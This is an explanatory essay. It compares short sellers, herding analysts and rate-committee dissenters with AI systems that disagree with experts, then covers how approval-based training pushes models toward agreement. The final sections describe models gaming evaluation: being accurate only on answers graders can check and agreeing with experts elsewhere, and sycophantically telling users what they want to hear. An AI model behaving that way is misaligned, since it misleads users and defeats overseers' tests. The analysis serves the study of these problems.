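A fall in a company's share price after a short seller accuses it is weak evidence that the accusation is true. Around the announcement, the abnormal return averaged −10.8% for campaigns that Appel and Fos classed as successful and −6.9% for the others. After 200 days, the return was about 25 percentage points lower for the successful campaigns. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since news that confirms an allegation usually lowers the price too.

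According to Appel and Fos, Kartapanis (2019) found that about 30% of activist short sellers' fraud allegations were eventually borne out. *Activist Short Sellers* (2023), an article by the student investment club BSIC, gives the same percentage for a sample of 159 alleged frauds, probably from the same research.

Brendel and Ryans applied stricter tests to 351 reports on US-listed companies by 25 activists. Of these reports, 54% alleged securities fraud. At least three quarters of the companies had a negative abnormal return in the three days around publication, and the average abnormal return over about three months was −17%. Yet the SEC took accounting enforcement action against only 6% of the companies. Even if all of those had been accused of fraud, the SEC would have acted on only about one fraud allegation in nine. Restatements were more common, at 15% of companies. About half the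 companies kept their listing and their independence and faced no enforcement action.

| Source | Cases | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel and Ryans | 351 activist reports | Negative abnormal return around publication | At least 75% |
| Gargano and colleagues | Shorted shares in about 4,000 US stocks | Position in profit, before fees | 47% |
| Appel and Fos | Campaigns with a specific allegation | Later events bore out the allegation | 34% |
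| Kartapanis | Activists' fraud allegations | Later evidence confirmed fraud | About 30% |
| Brendel and Ryans | 351 activist reports | SEC accounting enforcement action | 6% |

The samples differ, so not all rows of the table are directly comparable. But the two rows from Brendel and Ryans cover the same reports, and the share counted as right is at least 75% under one test and 6% under the other.

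The low figures probably understate how often short sellers are right. An unconfirmed allegation may still be true, and the SEC leaves some real frauds alone because it weighs the cost of an investigation against the penalty it might win. However, a loose test can make short sellers look right more often than they are. A quarter of the companies in Brendel and Ryans's sample lost their stock exchange listing, but similar companies that no activist had attacked also lost theirs at a rate of 1–2% a month. Those similar companies faced almost no enforcement actions, so the 6% enforcement rate is better evidence for the short sellers than the 25% delisting rate.

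### Being wrong most of the time and still beating the consensus

Whether a confirmation rate of one in three is poor depends on what everyone else thought. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $60 if it were a fraud and $110 if investigators cleared it. If the price is $100, investors are behaving roughly as if the chance of fraud were 20%. A short seller makes $40 if there is fraud, loses $10 if there isn't, and pays $5 in fees either way, so the trade breaks even if the chance of fraud is 30%. A short seller who bets against many such companies, 35% of which are frauds, will be wrong about most of them and still make an average of $2.50 a share.

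This short seller needs to believe only that the market has underestimated the risk of fraud at a company, even if fraud there is unlikely. Whether 30% is a good record therefore depends on how likely investors thought fraud was beforehand. If they put the chance at one in fifty, the activists knew a great deal. None of these studies measures investors' estimates directly, but similar companies faced almost no enforcement actions, which suggests the estimates were low.

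An AI can dissent in the same way. Suppose experts think there is a 2% chance that a drug damages the liver, and an AI says 30%. If the AI makes many claims like this and the damage turns up in three cases out of ten, it will lose most of its disputes on a tally of who was right, even though its estimates are far better than the experts'. The formula for yes/no disputes in the previous section treats each side as either right or wrong, so it can't show that the AI's estimates are better. A principal who wants to judge such an AI should ask it for probabilities and record them.

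### Analysts who leave the crowd

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and the average of their forecasts is a convenient measure of consensus. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified a new forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. If an analyst had forecast earnings of $2.00 a share and the consensus was $2.10, a new forecast of $2.05 would be herding, while $2.15 or $1.95 would be bold.

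Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a large brokerage or followed fewer industries. This suggests that many of the bold forecasts came from analysts with good reason to trust their own judgment. Analysts with weaker records may have herded because they knew less, or because being wrong alone would have hurt their careers more.

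Clement and Tse's results don't show that departing from the crowd improves a forecast. They compared individual forecasts with each other, and an analyst can beat a colleague who herds without beating the average of all analysts. They also counted very small departures. *Local versus foreign analysts' forecast accuracy* (2021), however, cites several studies in which herding improved forecasts, which could easily happen when analysts who know little copy those who know more.

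### Forecasters who called the crash

Larger departures from consensus seem less likely to be right. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one, while someone who overreacts to every hint will predict them often and sometimes be right.

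Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 careful forecasters and 20 reckless ones try to predict recessions, which come once in 20 years. The reckless ones predict a recession every other year, whatever the evidence. One in ten of the careful ones predicts a recession before a real one, and one in a hundred wrongly predicts one in an ordinary year. When a recession arrives, eight careful forecasters and ten reckless ones have predicted it, so the reckless are a fifth of all forecasters but more than half of those who were right. Yet a careful forecaster's prediction of a recession comes true about a third of the time, compared with one time in twenty for a reckless forecaster's.

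Denrell and Fang tested the idea with two laboratory experiments and a *Wall Street Journal* survey of about 50 economists. According to RealClearMarkets' *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they took the survey's predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and called an outcome extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. They then compared each economist's accuracy on extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the economists closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, and that those who had been spectacularly right once or twice with contrarian predictions were wrong more often than not. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warned that awards for forecaster of the year might go to "a procession of cranks."

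Three years is a short time to judge anyone who warns of rare disasters. An economist who spent 2002 to 2005 warning about a housing crash would have looked foolish in these data, which end before the financial crisis of 2008. In an average accuracy score, a warning that would have saved people a great deal of money also counts no more than any other forecast. Neither objection affects the argument about overreaction, because that argument concerns what one successful call shows about the person who made it, and telling a careful forecaster from a reckless one requires counting the false alarms too.

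Denrell and Fang's finding is compatible with Clement and Tse's. Clement and Tse looked at all bold forecasts, most of which may have been close to the consensus, while Denrell and Fang picked out people who had succeeded with extreme ones. An analyst whose forecast is a few cents from the consensus probably has some information about the company, but an economist whose forecast is 20% away from everyone else's needs much better information to justify it.

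### Dissent on interest rate committees

The Bank of England's interest-rate committee publishes how each member voted, so outsiders can see who disagreed and in which direction. Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) used the votes from 1997 to 2002 to test whether dissent predicts later decisions. She measured dissent at each meeting as the average rate members voted for minus the rate the committee set. If two of nine members vote for a rate a quarter of a percentage point higher, the difference is about 0.06 percentage points.

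Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, confirmed her finding that this difference predicts the next change in rates. They found the same in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Sweden, even after allowing for what financial markets expected. Publicity can't explain the whole result, because the Polish central bank released its votes only after the following meeting, and those votes still predicted what the bank did.

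Horváth and colleagues also looked at meetings where at least a quarter of the members dissented and the committee left rates unchanged. In Britain, the committee moved rates the dissenters' way at the next meeting 54% of the time. In the other four countries, the figure was between 64% and 80%. These are good results for a minority, since the committee could also have held rates again or moved them the other way. A single member's dissent was a much less reliable predictor of the next decision.

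A view held by a large minority can still lose all its support. EnergyExch's *UK MPC Official Bank Rate Votes* shows that in February 2026, four of the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted to cut rates and lost by one vote. In March all nine voted to hold rates, and by June two were voting to raise them.

But the next vote doesn't show whether the dissenters were right. The February dissenters may have made the better decision with the information they had, then changed their minds when new information arrived. Dissenters who win their colleagues over may also lead them into a mistake. To know whether a rate cut in February would have been better, we would need to see how the economy would have done with one. Gerlach-Kristen's method measures whether dissent predicts where the consensus will move. That is useful, especially when the consensus responds to evidence,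 but an AI could score well on such a test just by predicting how experts will change their minds.

### Why the famous cases mislead

Most people know about short selling from its successes. UNSW BusinessThink's *Responding to activist short seller attacks* reports a consensus that activists' analysis is "usually accurate." Its examples are Let's Gowex, a Spanish company that collapsed after the activist firm Gotham City Research accused it of accounting fraud, and Sino-Forest, where another activist firm, Muddy Waters, exposed fraud. The article then discusses Brendel and Ryans's study, whose figures are much more mixed. The study's sample excludes Gowex because it had no US listing.

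Lewis objected that citing famous mavericks introduces *survivorship bias*. Filmmakers rarely tell the story of a short seller who accused a sound company of fraud and lost money. Short sellers also have good reason to publicize their successes. Hindenburg Research, for example, published a list of its past reports and what later happened to the companies, including one that went bankrupt and another whose chief executive was a fugitive. Every entry may be accurate, but a reader can calculate a success rate from such a list only if it includes all the reports that led nowhere.

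Researchers reduce this bias by deciding in advance which cases to include and then counting all of them. Brendel and Ryans collected every report by the short sellers they studied, including some that failed badly. After three reports by an activist called The Emperor Has No Clothes, the average abnormal return over about three months was +249%. Anyone who had followed that advice could have lost more than twice the original value of the position. The study required at least two reports from each short seller, so it still leaves out those who gave up after one. People whose first report fails are probably more likely to give up.

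An AI's developer has the same temptation to advertise the cases where its system was right and the experts were wrong. The obvious protection is to log every dissent when the AI makes it, before anyone knows the outcome.

### What it costs to disagree

Short selling is expensive, so even a complete count of short sellers' results covers an unusual group of dissenters. In the fraud example above, anyone who thought the chance of fraud was over 20% would expect to gain from a free short sale. With $5 in fees, the trader has to think it is over 30%, and with $15, over 50%. Kelley and Tetlock suggest that private short sellers do well partly because these costs deter people with only a vague suspicion. In older data from one broker, only 13% of private investors had ever sold short. These investors also traded more and owned more shares than the others, so experience may explain part of their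 success.

Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas reasoned that someone who bets heavily despite high costs must have strong evidence, and they tested this on activists' fraud campaigns. They summarize the results in *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* on CLS Blue Sky Blog. Shares did 25 percentage points worse in the year after campaigns preceded by heavy short selling than after those preceded by little. The link held after allowing for each activist's earlier record, and was stronger when borrowing the shares was expensive or the price had been rising, both of which make a short position harder to maintain. Heavy shorting was also associated with more restatements, lawsuits and delistings. Some of it may have come from other traders who had noticed the same problems, but they too were risking money on their view.

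The high cost of short selling removes a lot of careless dissent. By contrast, an economist who predicts a crash on television loses almost nothing by being wrong, and may become famous for being right once. But cost is an imperfect filter. Some activist short sellers profit by publishing misleading reports, while some people who are right stay out because they can't afford to wait, or because they fear the lawsuits and other attacks by target companies that the economist Owen Lamont has studied.

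An AI is more like the economist on television than the short seller, because it has no money at stake and can produce a thousand objections to expert opinion in an afternoon. About 30% of short sellers' accusations hold up, but those short sellers had already decided that their evidence was worth risking money on. A principal therefore shouldn't assume that an AI's accusations will hold up as often.

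## Why correct short sellers are penalized before they are proved right

A short seller who is right about a company can lose money for years before the share price falls, and some lose so much that they have to give up before it does. Economists study this problem as one of the *limits to arbitrage*, the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a price themselves. *Arbitrage* here means trading against a price believed to be wrong, to profit when the market corrects it.

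These limits matter even when anyone can prove the market wrong with simple arithmetic. On March 2, 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and said 3Com shareholders would receive about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share later that year. Palm closed that day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. Investors were pricing the rest of 3Com's business at minus $22 billion. Gromb and Vayanos (2010) report in *Limits of Arbitrage* that the prices stayed inconsistent for about two months because shorting Palm cost too much for traders to profit from the error.

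### Losing other people's money

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, start from the fact that people who can spot a wrong price rarely have enough money of their own to correct it. They manage money for investors who don't fully understand what they are doing. The model has three groups:

- *noise traders*, who misjudge what an asset is worth
- specialists, who know what it is worth
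- investors, who supply the specialists' money but see only their returns

At the first of three dates, noise traders have pushed the price too low and the specialists buy. At the second, the noise traders either realize their mistake or become even more pessimistic. At the third, everyone learns the true value and the price matches it. The specialists are certain to profit if they can keep their position until then. The specialists are betting that the price will rise, but the same reasoning applies to short sellers.

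Investors decide how much money to leave with the specialists by looking at how they have done so far. The model describes this with a simple equation:

F₂ = F₁ × (ax + 1 − a)

F₁ is the fund's size at the first date and F₂ its size at the second. The fund's return is x, so x is 0.8 after a 20% loss. The sensitivity, a, measures how strongly investors react and is at least 1.

Suppose a fully invested $100 fund loses 20% on its position. If a is 1, investors withdraw nothing and the fund keeps $80. If a is 2.5, the fund is left with 100 × (2.5 × 0.8 + 1 − 2.5), or $50, because it lost $20 in the market and investors withdrew another $30.

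Now suppose the fund had bought ten shares at $10, knowing that they were worth $12. Each share offered a profit of 20% at that price and offers 50% after the price falls to $8, so the fund should be buying more. Instead it has to sell 3.75 shares to pay out the $30. When the price finally reaches $12, the remaining 6.25 shares are worth $75. Together with the $30 they withdrew, the investors have $105. They would have had $120 if they had left their money in the fund.

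Forced sales also push the price further from the asset's value. In one of Shleifer and Vishny's numerical examples, converted into dollars, an asset is worth $100 million but noise traders alone would price it at $70 million. Specialists spend $20 million on it, which raises the price to $90 million. Then the noise traders lower their valuation by another $10 million. If the specialists still had $20 million, the price would fall to $80 million. But with a sensitivity of only 1.2, losses and withdrawals leave them with $16.4 million, and the price falls to $76.4 million. The potential profit rises from 11% to 31%, yet the specialists own less of the asset than before.

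Specialists who expect this will bet less at the start. In the same example, they keep some cash in reserve if they think there is more than a 35% chance that the noise traders will become more pessimistic. If the chance is 50%, they initially invest only $17.4 million. Because they fear losing their investors, they correct the price less, even if the noise traders then stop being pessimistic and nobody withdraws any money.

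Short sellers also face the problem that a losing short position grows. Say a fund with $100 of capital shorts $50 worth of shares and the price rises 40%. The fund has lost $20, and the shares it owes are now worth $70, or seven-eighths of its remaining capital. If investors withdraw $30 as before, the fund has only $50 of capital against the $70 worth of shares it owes. To reduce its short position to half its capital again, it must buy back $45 worth, which pushes the price up further.

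US bank shares followed a pattern similar to the model's in 1990 and 1991. According to Shleifer and Vishny, many investors who specialize in cheap shares bought them as prices fell. Prices kept falling, and many of these investors lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds had not survived to benefit.

The model leaves out some things that would help the specialists. Investors often take time to react, a fund with several different bets may not lose on all of them at once, and traders with fresh money could step in. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that enough fresh money arrives in a crisis, because traders from other markets lack the knowledge and reputation to raise it. They also acknowledge that if a price starts to recover gradually, the specialists' early gains attract more money from sensitive investors, which speeds up the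 correction.

### When other traders are the risk

A trader may have to close a position early even if no investor withdraws, for example because a lender wants its shares back. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) analyzes this danger using two imaginary assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can exchange the first for $1 at any time. The second should also be worth $1, but its price changes with the mood of the noise traders. Someone who shorts it at $1.20 may have to buy it back at $1.40 and lose 20 cents. Even a trader who has no doubt about what the asset is worth faces this *noise-trader risk*, because other people may become even more mistaken.

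Informed traders respond by making smaller bets, which gives noise traders more influence over the price. Gromb and Vayanos point out that this result depends on special assumptions. Traders who could wait indefinitely would eliminate the mispricing, and later work showed that it also disappears if the model includes limits on borrowing. But Gromb and Vayanos accept the broader point that unpredictable changes in demand discourage people from betting against a wrong price. How much this matters depends largely on how long the dissenter can wait.

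Informed traders also have to guess what other informed traders will do. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, study a price that corrects only when enough of them act. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 40 short sellers to bring a price down, and that one more trader discovers the problem each day. If they all act as soon as they know, the first has to pay borrowing fees for 39 days before the price falls. But nobody knows how many others have already noticed, so each has a reason to wait until more of them probably have. This waiting keeps the price wrong for longer, and it can continue even after all of them know the price is wrong.

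Abreu and Brunnermeier call this *synchronization risk*. The traders in their model, unlike the specialists in Shleifer and Vishny's, together have enough money to correct the price at any time. They wait longer when a short position costs more to hold and when they discover the problem at more widely scattered times. They correct large errors sooner because the potential profit is bigger. They also have little reason to investigate a problem that everyone else is ignoring, even if it is more important than the one everyone is discussing.

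In the model in *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), the price of an overpriced asset keeps rising, so informed traders do better by owning it for a while and trying to sell just before the crash. Most of them own the asset even though they all think its price is too high, so their behavior is a poor guide to their opinions. Minor news can then cause a huge fall, because it gives them all a signal to sell at once.

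### How often prices move the wrong way first

Stice-Lawrence, Wong and Zhao (2021), in *How Can Bad News Increase Price?*, examined 1,427 public attacks by short sellers on US-listed companies between 2006 and 2020. The share price rose on the day of the attack in 29% of cases. Of these rises, 53% fully reversed within about three months, compared with 34% of first-day falls. About one attack in seven therefore produced a rise that later reversed.

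In December 2017, for example, Hindenburg Research published a critical report on the cryptocurrency company Riot Blockchain. The shares rose 46% that day and kept rising for several days, but had lost the first day's gain by the end of the quarter.

Stice-Lawrence and colleagues attribute many of these temporary rises to *short squeezes*. In a squeeze, a rising price forces some short sellers to buy back shares, which pushes the price higher and forces others to buy too. By their estimates, short sellers lost about $70 million in each of 204 suspected squeezes and made about $35 million in each of 1,018 cases where the price fell immediately. Squeezes therefore cost short sellers around 40% of what they made from the successful attacks. The loss estimate is probably too high because it assumes that short sellers bought back their shares at the highest price reached shortly after the attack.

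The difference in reversal rates is weaker evidence of squeezes than it looks. The shares of attacked companies kept drifting down on average, which would make early rises reverse more often than early falls even without squeezes. Stice-Lawrence and colleagues have other evidence, including unusually heavy buying by short sellers in the suspected cases. But the cause of a price rise matters less to a short seller who can't afford to wait for the reversal, because the loss comes first whether the price rose from a squeeze or because investors misjudged the report.

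The price fell immediately in about 70% of cases, so most activists did not lose money before the price fell. Activists publish their research partly to bring the price down sooner. Short sellers who don't publish may wait much longer, which fits the previous section's finding that more than half of all shorted shares were showing a loss.

Companies sometimes add to the pressure. Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* examines 266 companies that publicly fought short sellers between 1977 and 2002. Some accused the short sellers of lying, sued them or asked regulators to investigate. Others asked shareholders to stop lending out their shares, hoping to cause a squeeze. Over the next year, these companies' shares trailed the market by an average of 2.3% a month, or about 25% in total. They continued to do badly for two more years.

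One of these companies was Solv-Ex, which said it could extract oil cheaply from tar-laden sand. Short sellers called it a fraud. In February 1996, the company suggested that shareholders take physical delivery of their share certificates, which would remove the shares from the lending market. The price rose from about $25 to $35 in under three weeks, so someone who had shorted the stock at the start of the month was down more than 40%. Solv-Ex left the stock exchange in July 1997 at $4.25 and went bankrupt that year. In 2000 a court ruled that it had defrauded investors.

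The rise in Solv-Ex's price was unusually large. In 24 cases where companies urged shareholders not to lend their shares, the average gain around the announcement was only 4.6% relative to the market, too small to distinguish from chance in so few cases. Lamont's main result is much firmer, but it doesn't show that short sellers in general are right, because a company that knows it has something to hide may be more likely to attack its critics. It also doesn't show that short sellers made money, because many of these shares were hard to borrow and lawsuits are expensive.

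Even so, Lamont concludes that short sellers usually turn out to be right in these public battles. When Congress held hearings on short selling in 1989, officials from three companies testified against it. Prosecutors later charged the presidents of two of the companies with fraud, and the SEC found that the third had made misleading statements. This suggests that a principal has no reason to trust an AI less just because the people it criticized react angrily.

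### Wirecard and Tiger Management

In February 2016, short sellers writing under the name Zatarra published a report accusing Wirecard, a German payments company, of fraud and money laundering. The shares dropped sharply but recovered, and German authorities investigated the short sellers for market manipulation. In September 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, and its shares rose above €190.

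The *Financial Times* reported evidence of accounting fraud at Wirecard in January 2019. The German financial regulator, BaFin, responded in February by banning new short positions in the company for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers. On June 18, 2020, Wirecard disclosed that its auditor could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion in cash. The company filed for insolvency a week later.

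Someone who shorted Wirecard at about €40 in early 2016 could have made at most €40 a share, and would have waited more than four years for it. When the share price peaked, they would have been losing over €150 a share. The 2016 report was only partly right, since it concentrated on money laundering and the company collapsed over missing cash. An investor could reasonably have doubted the report's details, but the rising share price was not good evidence that the company was honest.

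Tiger Management, Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, was hurt mainly by refusing to join a boom. In the late 1990s, Robertson thought technology shares were far too expensive and largely avoided them. Tiger's returns fell behind, and investors withdrew billions of dollars. Its assets shrank from over $20 billion in 1998 to about $6 billion, and on March 30, 2000, Robertson announced that it would close. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had peaked less than three weeks earlier and went on to lose more than three-quarters of its value.

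Robertson was right about technology, but Tiger's investors had other reasons to leave. The firm had lost heavily on the Japanese yen and on a large stake in US Airways. Investors who looked only at its returns couldn't easily tell how much of the losses came from being early on technology and how much from ordinary mistakes.

Going along with the crowd was also risky. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, also believed that technology shares were overvalued but owned them anyway. He resigned in April 2000 after large losses. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote his explanation: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

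### Why investors are often right to leave

Shleifer and Vishny describe such withdrawals as rational, even though these stories make investors look foolish. A fund can lose money because of bad luck, because a wrong price has become more wrong, or because its manager isn't very good. Investors who can't tell which has happened should become less confident in the manager. If they already knew exactly how good the manager was, a loss could not lower their opinion and might only mean that the opportunity had improved. The more managers differ in ability, and the less investors know about it, the more sense it makes to react to losses.

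A sound strategy can look bad for a long time. Shleifer and Vishny report that buying shares that were cheap relative to measures such as company profits or assets beat the market in only about 60% of one-year periods, though much more reliably over five years. A manager who followed this strategy would trail the market in about four years out of ten. Suppose that a poor manager trails it in six years out of ten, and that investors initially think a manager is equally likely to be good or poor. They should lower the chance that the manager is good to 40% after one bad year, 31% after two and 23% after three. Leaving after three bad years would be sensible, although nearly a quarter of the managers they left would be good.

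There is some direct evidence that short sellers' early losses are a sign that they are wrong. As the previous section described, heavy short selling predicted poor returns when some of the short sellers were already making money, but not when all of them were losing. An investor who backed only the short sellers who were ahead would have dropped some who were right but avoided many who were wrong.

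Sensible decisions by individual investors can add up to a bad result for the market. Gromb and Vayanos describe a model in which investors withdraw because they correctly suspect that some managers are inefficient. The withdrawals force managers to sell, and prices move away from their true values before gradually returning. An investor who leaves a good manager can usually find another, so the mistake does little harm, but a principal who stops listening to the only source that disagrees with the experts may have nothing to replace it.

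### Losing trust in an AI too early

An AI can lose a principal's trust much as a fund loses capital. Suppose a bank uses an AI to look for loans its credit experts wrongly approved, and sets aside 100 hours a month to investigate the AI's warnings. Even if the AI is right, most of the borrowers it flags will keep paying for a year or two. If the bank counts each quarter without defaults as a failure by the AI and cuts the hours by 30% each time, only 24 hours a month will be left after a year. By the time the defaults begin, the bank will have stopped investigating most of the warnings.

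The bank's error is to treat a warning that hasn't come true yet as wrong. How much a quiet period should count against the AI depends on what the AI predicted. Suppose an AI gives a country a 30% chance of defaulting on its debt within ten years, while economists say 5%, and both think a default is equally likely in each of those years. The chance of a first year without a default is 97% according to the AI and 99.5% according to the economists. A principal who initially thought the two estimates were equally likely to be correct should now give the AI's estimate a 49.4% chance. After five years without a default, that chance should still be about 47%, so a principal who had lost most of their trust in the AI by then would be overreacting.

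If the AI had instead put the chance of default in the first year at 90%, a year without a default would be strong evidence that it was wrong. A principal should therefore record probabilities with dates. Without dates, it is hard to tell whether the AI was wrong or it is too soon to know.

Shleifer and Vishny expect investors to react more strongly to losses at new funds than at funds with long records. By the same reasoning, a principal has good reason to be wary of a new AI. But developers replace models often, so few stay in use long enough to build a record on questions that take years to settle. Unless the principal can show that an older model's record applies to its successor, the AI will always be in the position of a new fund.

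### Where an AI differs from a short seller

The comparison between short sellers and dissenting AIs holds best for how a principal can lose trust over time. It is a much weaker guide to how seriously to take an AI's dissent in the first place.

| | Short seller | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of being wrong | Loses money | None, unless a person imposes one |
| Cost of making an objection | Research, fees and collateral | Almost nothing |
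| Cost of waiting | Fees, and more collateral if the price rises | Almost nothing |
| What runs out | Capital | The principal's trust and time |
| Repeated objections | May come from traders with separate evidence | May come from copies of one model |
| Effect of a penalty | A smaller fund, or none | Less influence, or different answers after retraining |

An AI risks nothing by objecting, so the whole burden falls on the people who check its objections. A principal therefore has more reason to ration attention to an AI than to a short seller, and can reasonably demand better evidence before acting on its reports.

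Waiting is much easier for an AI than for a short seller. A short seller who is three years early may go bankrupt, but a recorded prediction takes almost no resources to keep, and neither a lender nor a change in public opinion can force anyone to withdraw it. Noise-trader risk affects an AI only if the principal lets other people's reactions determine how much to trust the AI. Some investment funds limit early withdrawals by contract, but a principal can simply decide not to judge a prediction until the evidence is in.

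Copies of one model could all report a problem on the same day, so they wouldn't have to wait for one another as Abreu and Brunnermeier's traders do. But they share the model's mistakes, so a principal should count their reports as roughly one opinion.

The most important difference is probably that an AI can be retrained. Closing Tiger didn't change Robertson's mind about technology shares, and anyone could still ask what he thought of them. A developer who penalizes an AI's dissents may change the answers it gives afterward. If the dissents were mistaken, that is the purpose of training. But if the developer penalized them before anyone knew who was right, the next version may repeat the consensus on questions where the earlier version had correctly rejected it. The principal might then take the AI's agreement with the experts as further evidence that they are right.

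Finance has a partial parallel, because traders also change their behavior when others judge them too early. *Outsized Arbitrage* (Makarov, 2020) models a fund manager whose investors check the fund's current value before the bet has paid off. If large purchases move the price, the manager can raise the reported value by buying more of what the fund already owns. This may help a good bet survive a bad period. But each purchase leaves the manager with a larger position to defend, and eventually the manager may pay more than the asset is worth. Makarov compares this to the "London Whale", a JPMorgan Chase trader whose enormous position in credit derivatives lost $6.2 billion in 2012.

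An AI can't buy shares to support its own prediction unless someone gives it the means. But if evaluators grade its dissents before the outcome is known, training could reward whatever makes a dissent look good at that point. The AI might become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, or it might object only where evaluators already have doubts. Makarov's model is about traders, so it can't show how often this happens in AI training.

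Unlike investors, developers can keep a copy of the model from before it was penalized and ask both versions the same question. If only the earlier version dissents, the principal still doesn't know which version is right, but does know that training caused the change, not new evidence about the question.

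## Why human advisers and trained models drift toward agreement

A developer can unintentionally train dissent out of a model by rewarding answers that match the graders' opinions. Employers have long had a similar problem. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that when a boss judges a worker's performance subjectively, the worker has an incentive to agree with the boss, even if the boss would rather hear the truth.

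### Guessing what the boss thinks

In a simplified example, a manager asks a worker to estimate how many units of a new product the company will sell. The manager can't see how hard the worker tries, and the sales figures will come too late to decide this year's bonus. So the manager makes a rough estimate too, and pays the bonus if the worker's figure is close to it.

This works well as long as the worker has no idea what the manager thinks. Both are estimating the same sales, so the worker can best guess the manager's figure by researching those sales carefully.

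Suppose the research points to 100,000 units, but a remark in a meeting suggests that the manager expects 60,000. If the research and the remark are equally good guides to the manager's figure, the worker's best guess is 80,000, and the worker reports that. The manager, who did expect 60,000, averages the two figures and plans for 70,000. An honest report would have led to a plan for 80,000. The manager's opinion now counts for three-quarters of the plan instead of half, and the manager can't easily correct for this without knowing what the worker heard.

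A fixed salary would remove the worker's reason to slant the report, but also the reason to do the research. Prendergast concluded that firms may sometimes do better by giving up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagree that firms have to choose. They show that an optimally designed contract leads the worker to both do the research and report it truthfully. If they are right, yes-men result from how firms grade their workers, and better grading could in theory get rid of them.

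### Being wrong alone

Advisers may also agree with one another when no boss has an opinion to guess. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) considered managers who care about their reputations. Some managers are able and others aren't, but nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. Able managers tend to rely on the same evidence, so they are often right together and sometimes wrong together. Employers can therefore blame a mistake on misleading evidence if several managers made it, but not if only one did.

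Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Say half of all managers are able, and the evidence they share points the right way 80% of the time. The other half do no better than a coin toss. A manager has to decide on an investment after seeing what a colleague chose. If employers assume that both managers follow their own judgment, the chance they should give that the second manager is able depends on how both decisions turn out:

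| | Colleague right | Colleague wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second manager right | 65% | 53% |
| Second manager wrong | 13% | 46% |

When the second manager's evidence contradicts the colleague's choice, each manager is equally likely to be right, because neither is known to be more able. If the second manager dissents, employers will later put the chance that this manager is able at 53% if the dissent proves right and 13% if it proves wrong, or 33% on average. If the second manager copies the colleague, the chance is 65% if both prove right and 46% if both prove wrong, or about 56% on average. Employers therefore rate a manager who is right alone below one who is right along with a colleague. Because copying gives the higher average, the second manager copies, and the employer never hears about the conflicting evidence.

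The incentive to copy depends on able managers making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a manager who turned out to be wrong would have a 29% chance of being able, whatever the colleague had done, and would gain nothing by copying. So the pressure to agree should be strongest in fields where the best experts all rely on the same evidence, which are also the fields where a principal learns least from their agreement.

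An AI's developer has a reputation to protect, even though the AI itself has no career at stake. Few people will blame the developer if a medical AI repeats a mistake that is in every textbook, but the developer may face lawsuits and bad publicity if the AI contradicts the textbooks and harms a patient. A developer could therefore prefer a model that agrees with experts, even on questions where its dissents would more often be right.

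### Grading answers that nobody can check

Training on human approval can recreate Prendergast's problem. In the usual method, human graders compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Graders can reward the correct answer if they can check it, but otherwise they have to rely on their own opinion or on what they think experts believe, as the manager did with the sales estimate.

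Suppose graders can check a share k of the answers, and on the rest they approve whichever answer agrees with the experts. On some yes/no question, a model gives a probability p that the experts are wrong. If it dissents, it wins approval only when the graders can check the answer and the model turns out to be right, which has a probability of kp. If it agrees with the experts, it wins approval in every other case, with a probability of 1 − kp. So dissent pays only if:

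kp > 1/2

When graders can check every answer, dissenting gives a model a higher expected reward than agreeing whenever the experts are probably wrong. When graders can check only 60% of answers, the model's confidence that the experts are wrong has to exceed 83%. When graders can check less than half, agreeing gives the higher expected reward even if the model is certain that the experts are wrong.

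This assumes the model can't tell which answers the graders will check. If it can, training may teach it to be accurate on those questions and to agree with the experts on the others. A developer who then tests the model on questions with known answers will find nothing wrong.

A model can drift toward agreement without intending to. Prendergast's worker decides to slant the report, whereas training just makes a model more likely to give the sort of answer that won approval before. The user's question often hints at which answer that is, because people tend to reveal what they think when they ask.

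*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what its user or evaluator appears to want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models of the time endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. The study was mostly about personal conflicts, where there is seldom an expert consensus, but it suggests that training a model on users' approval rewards agreement.

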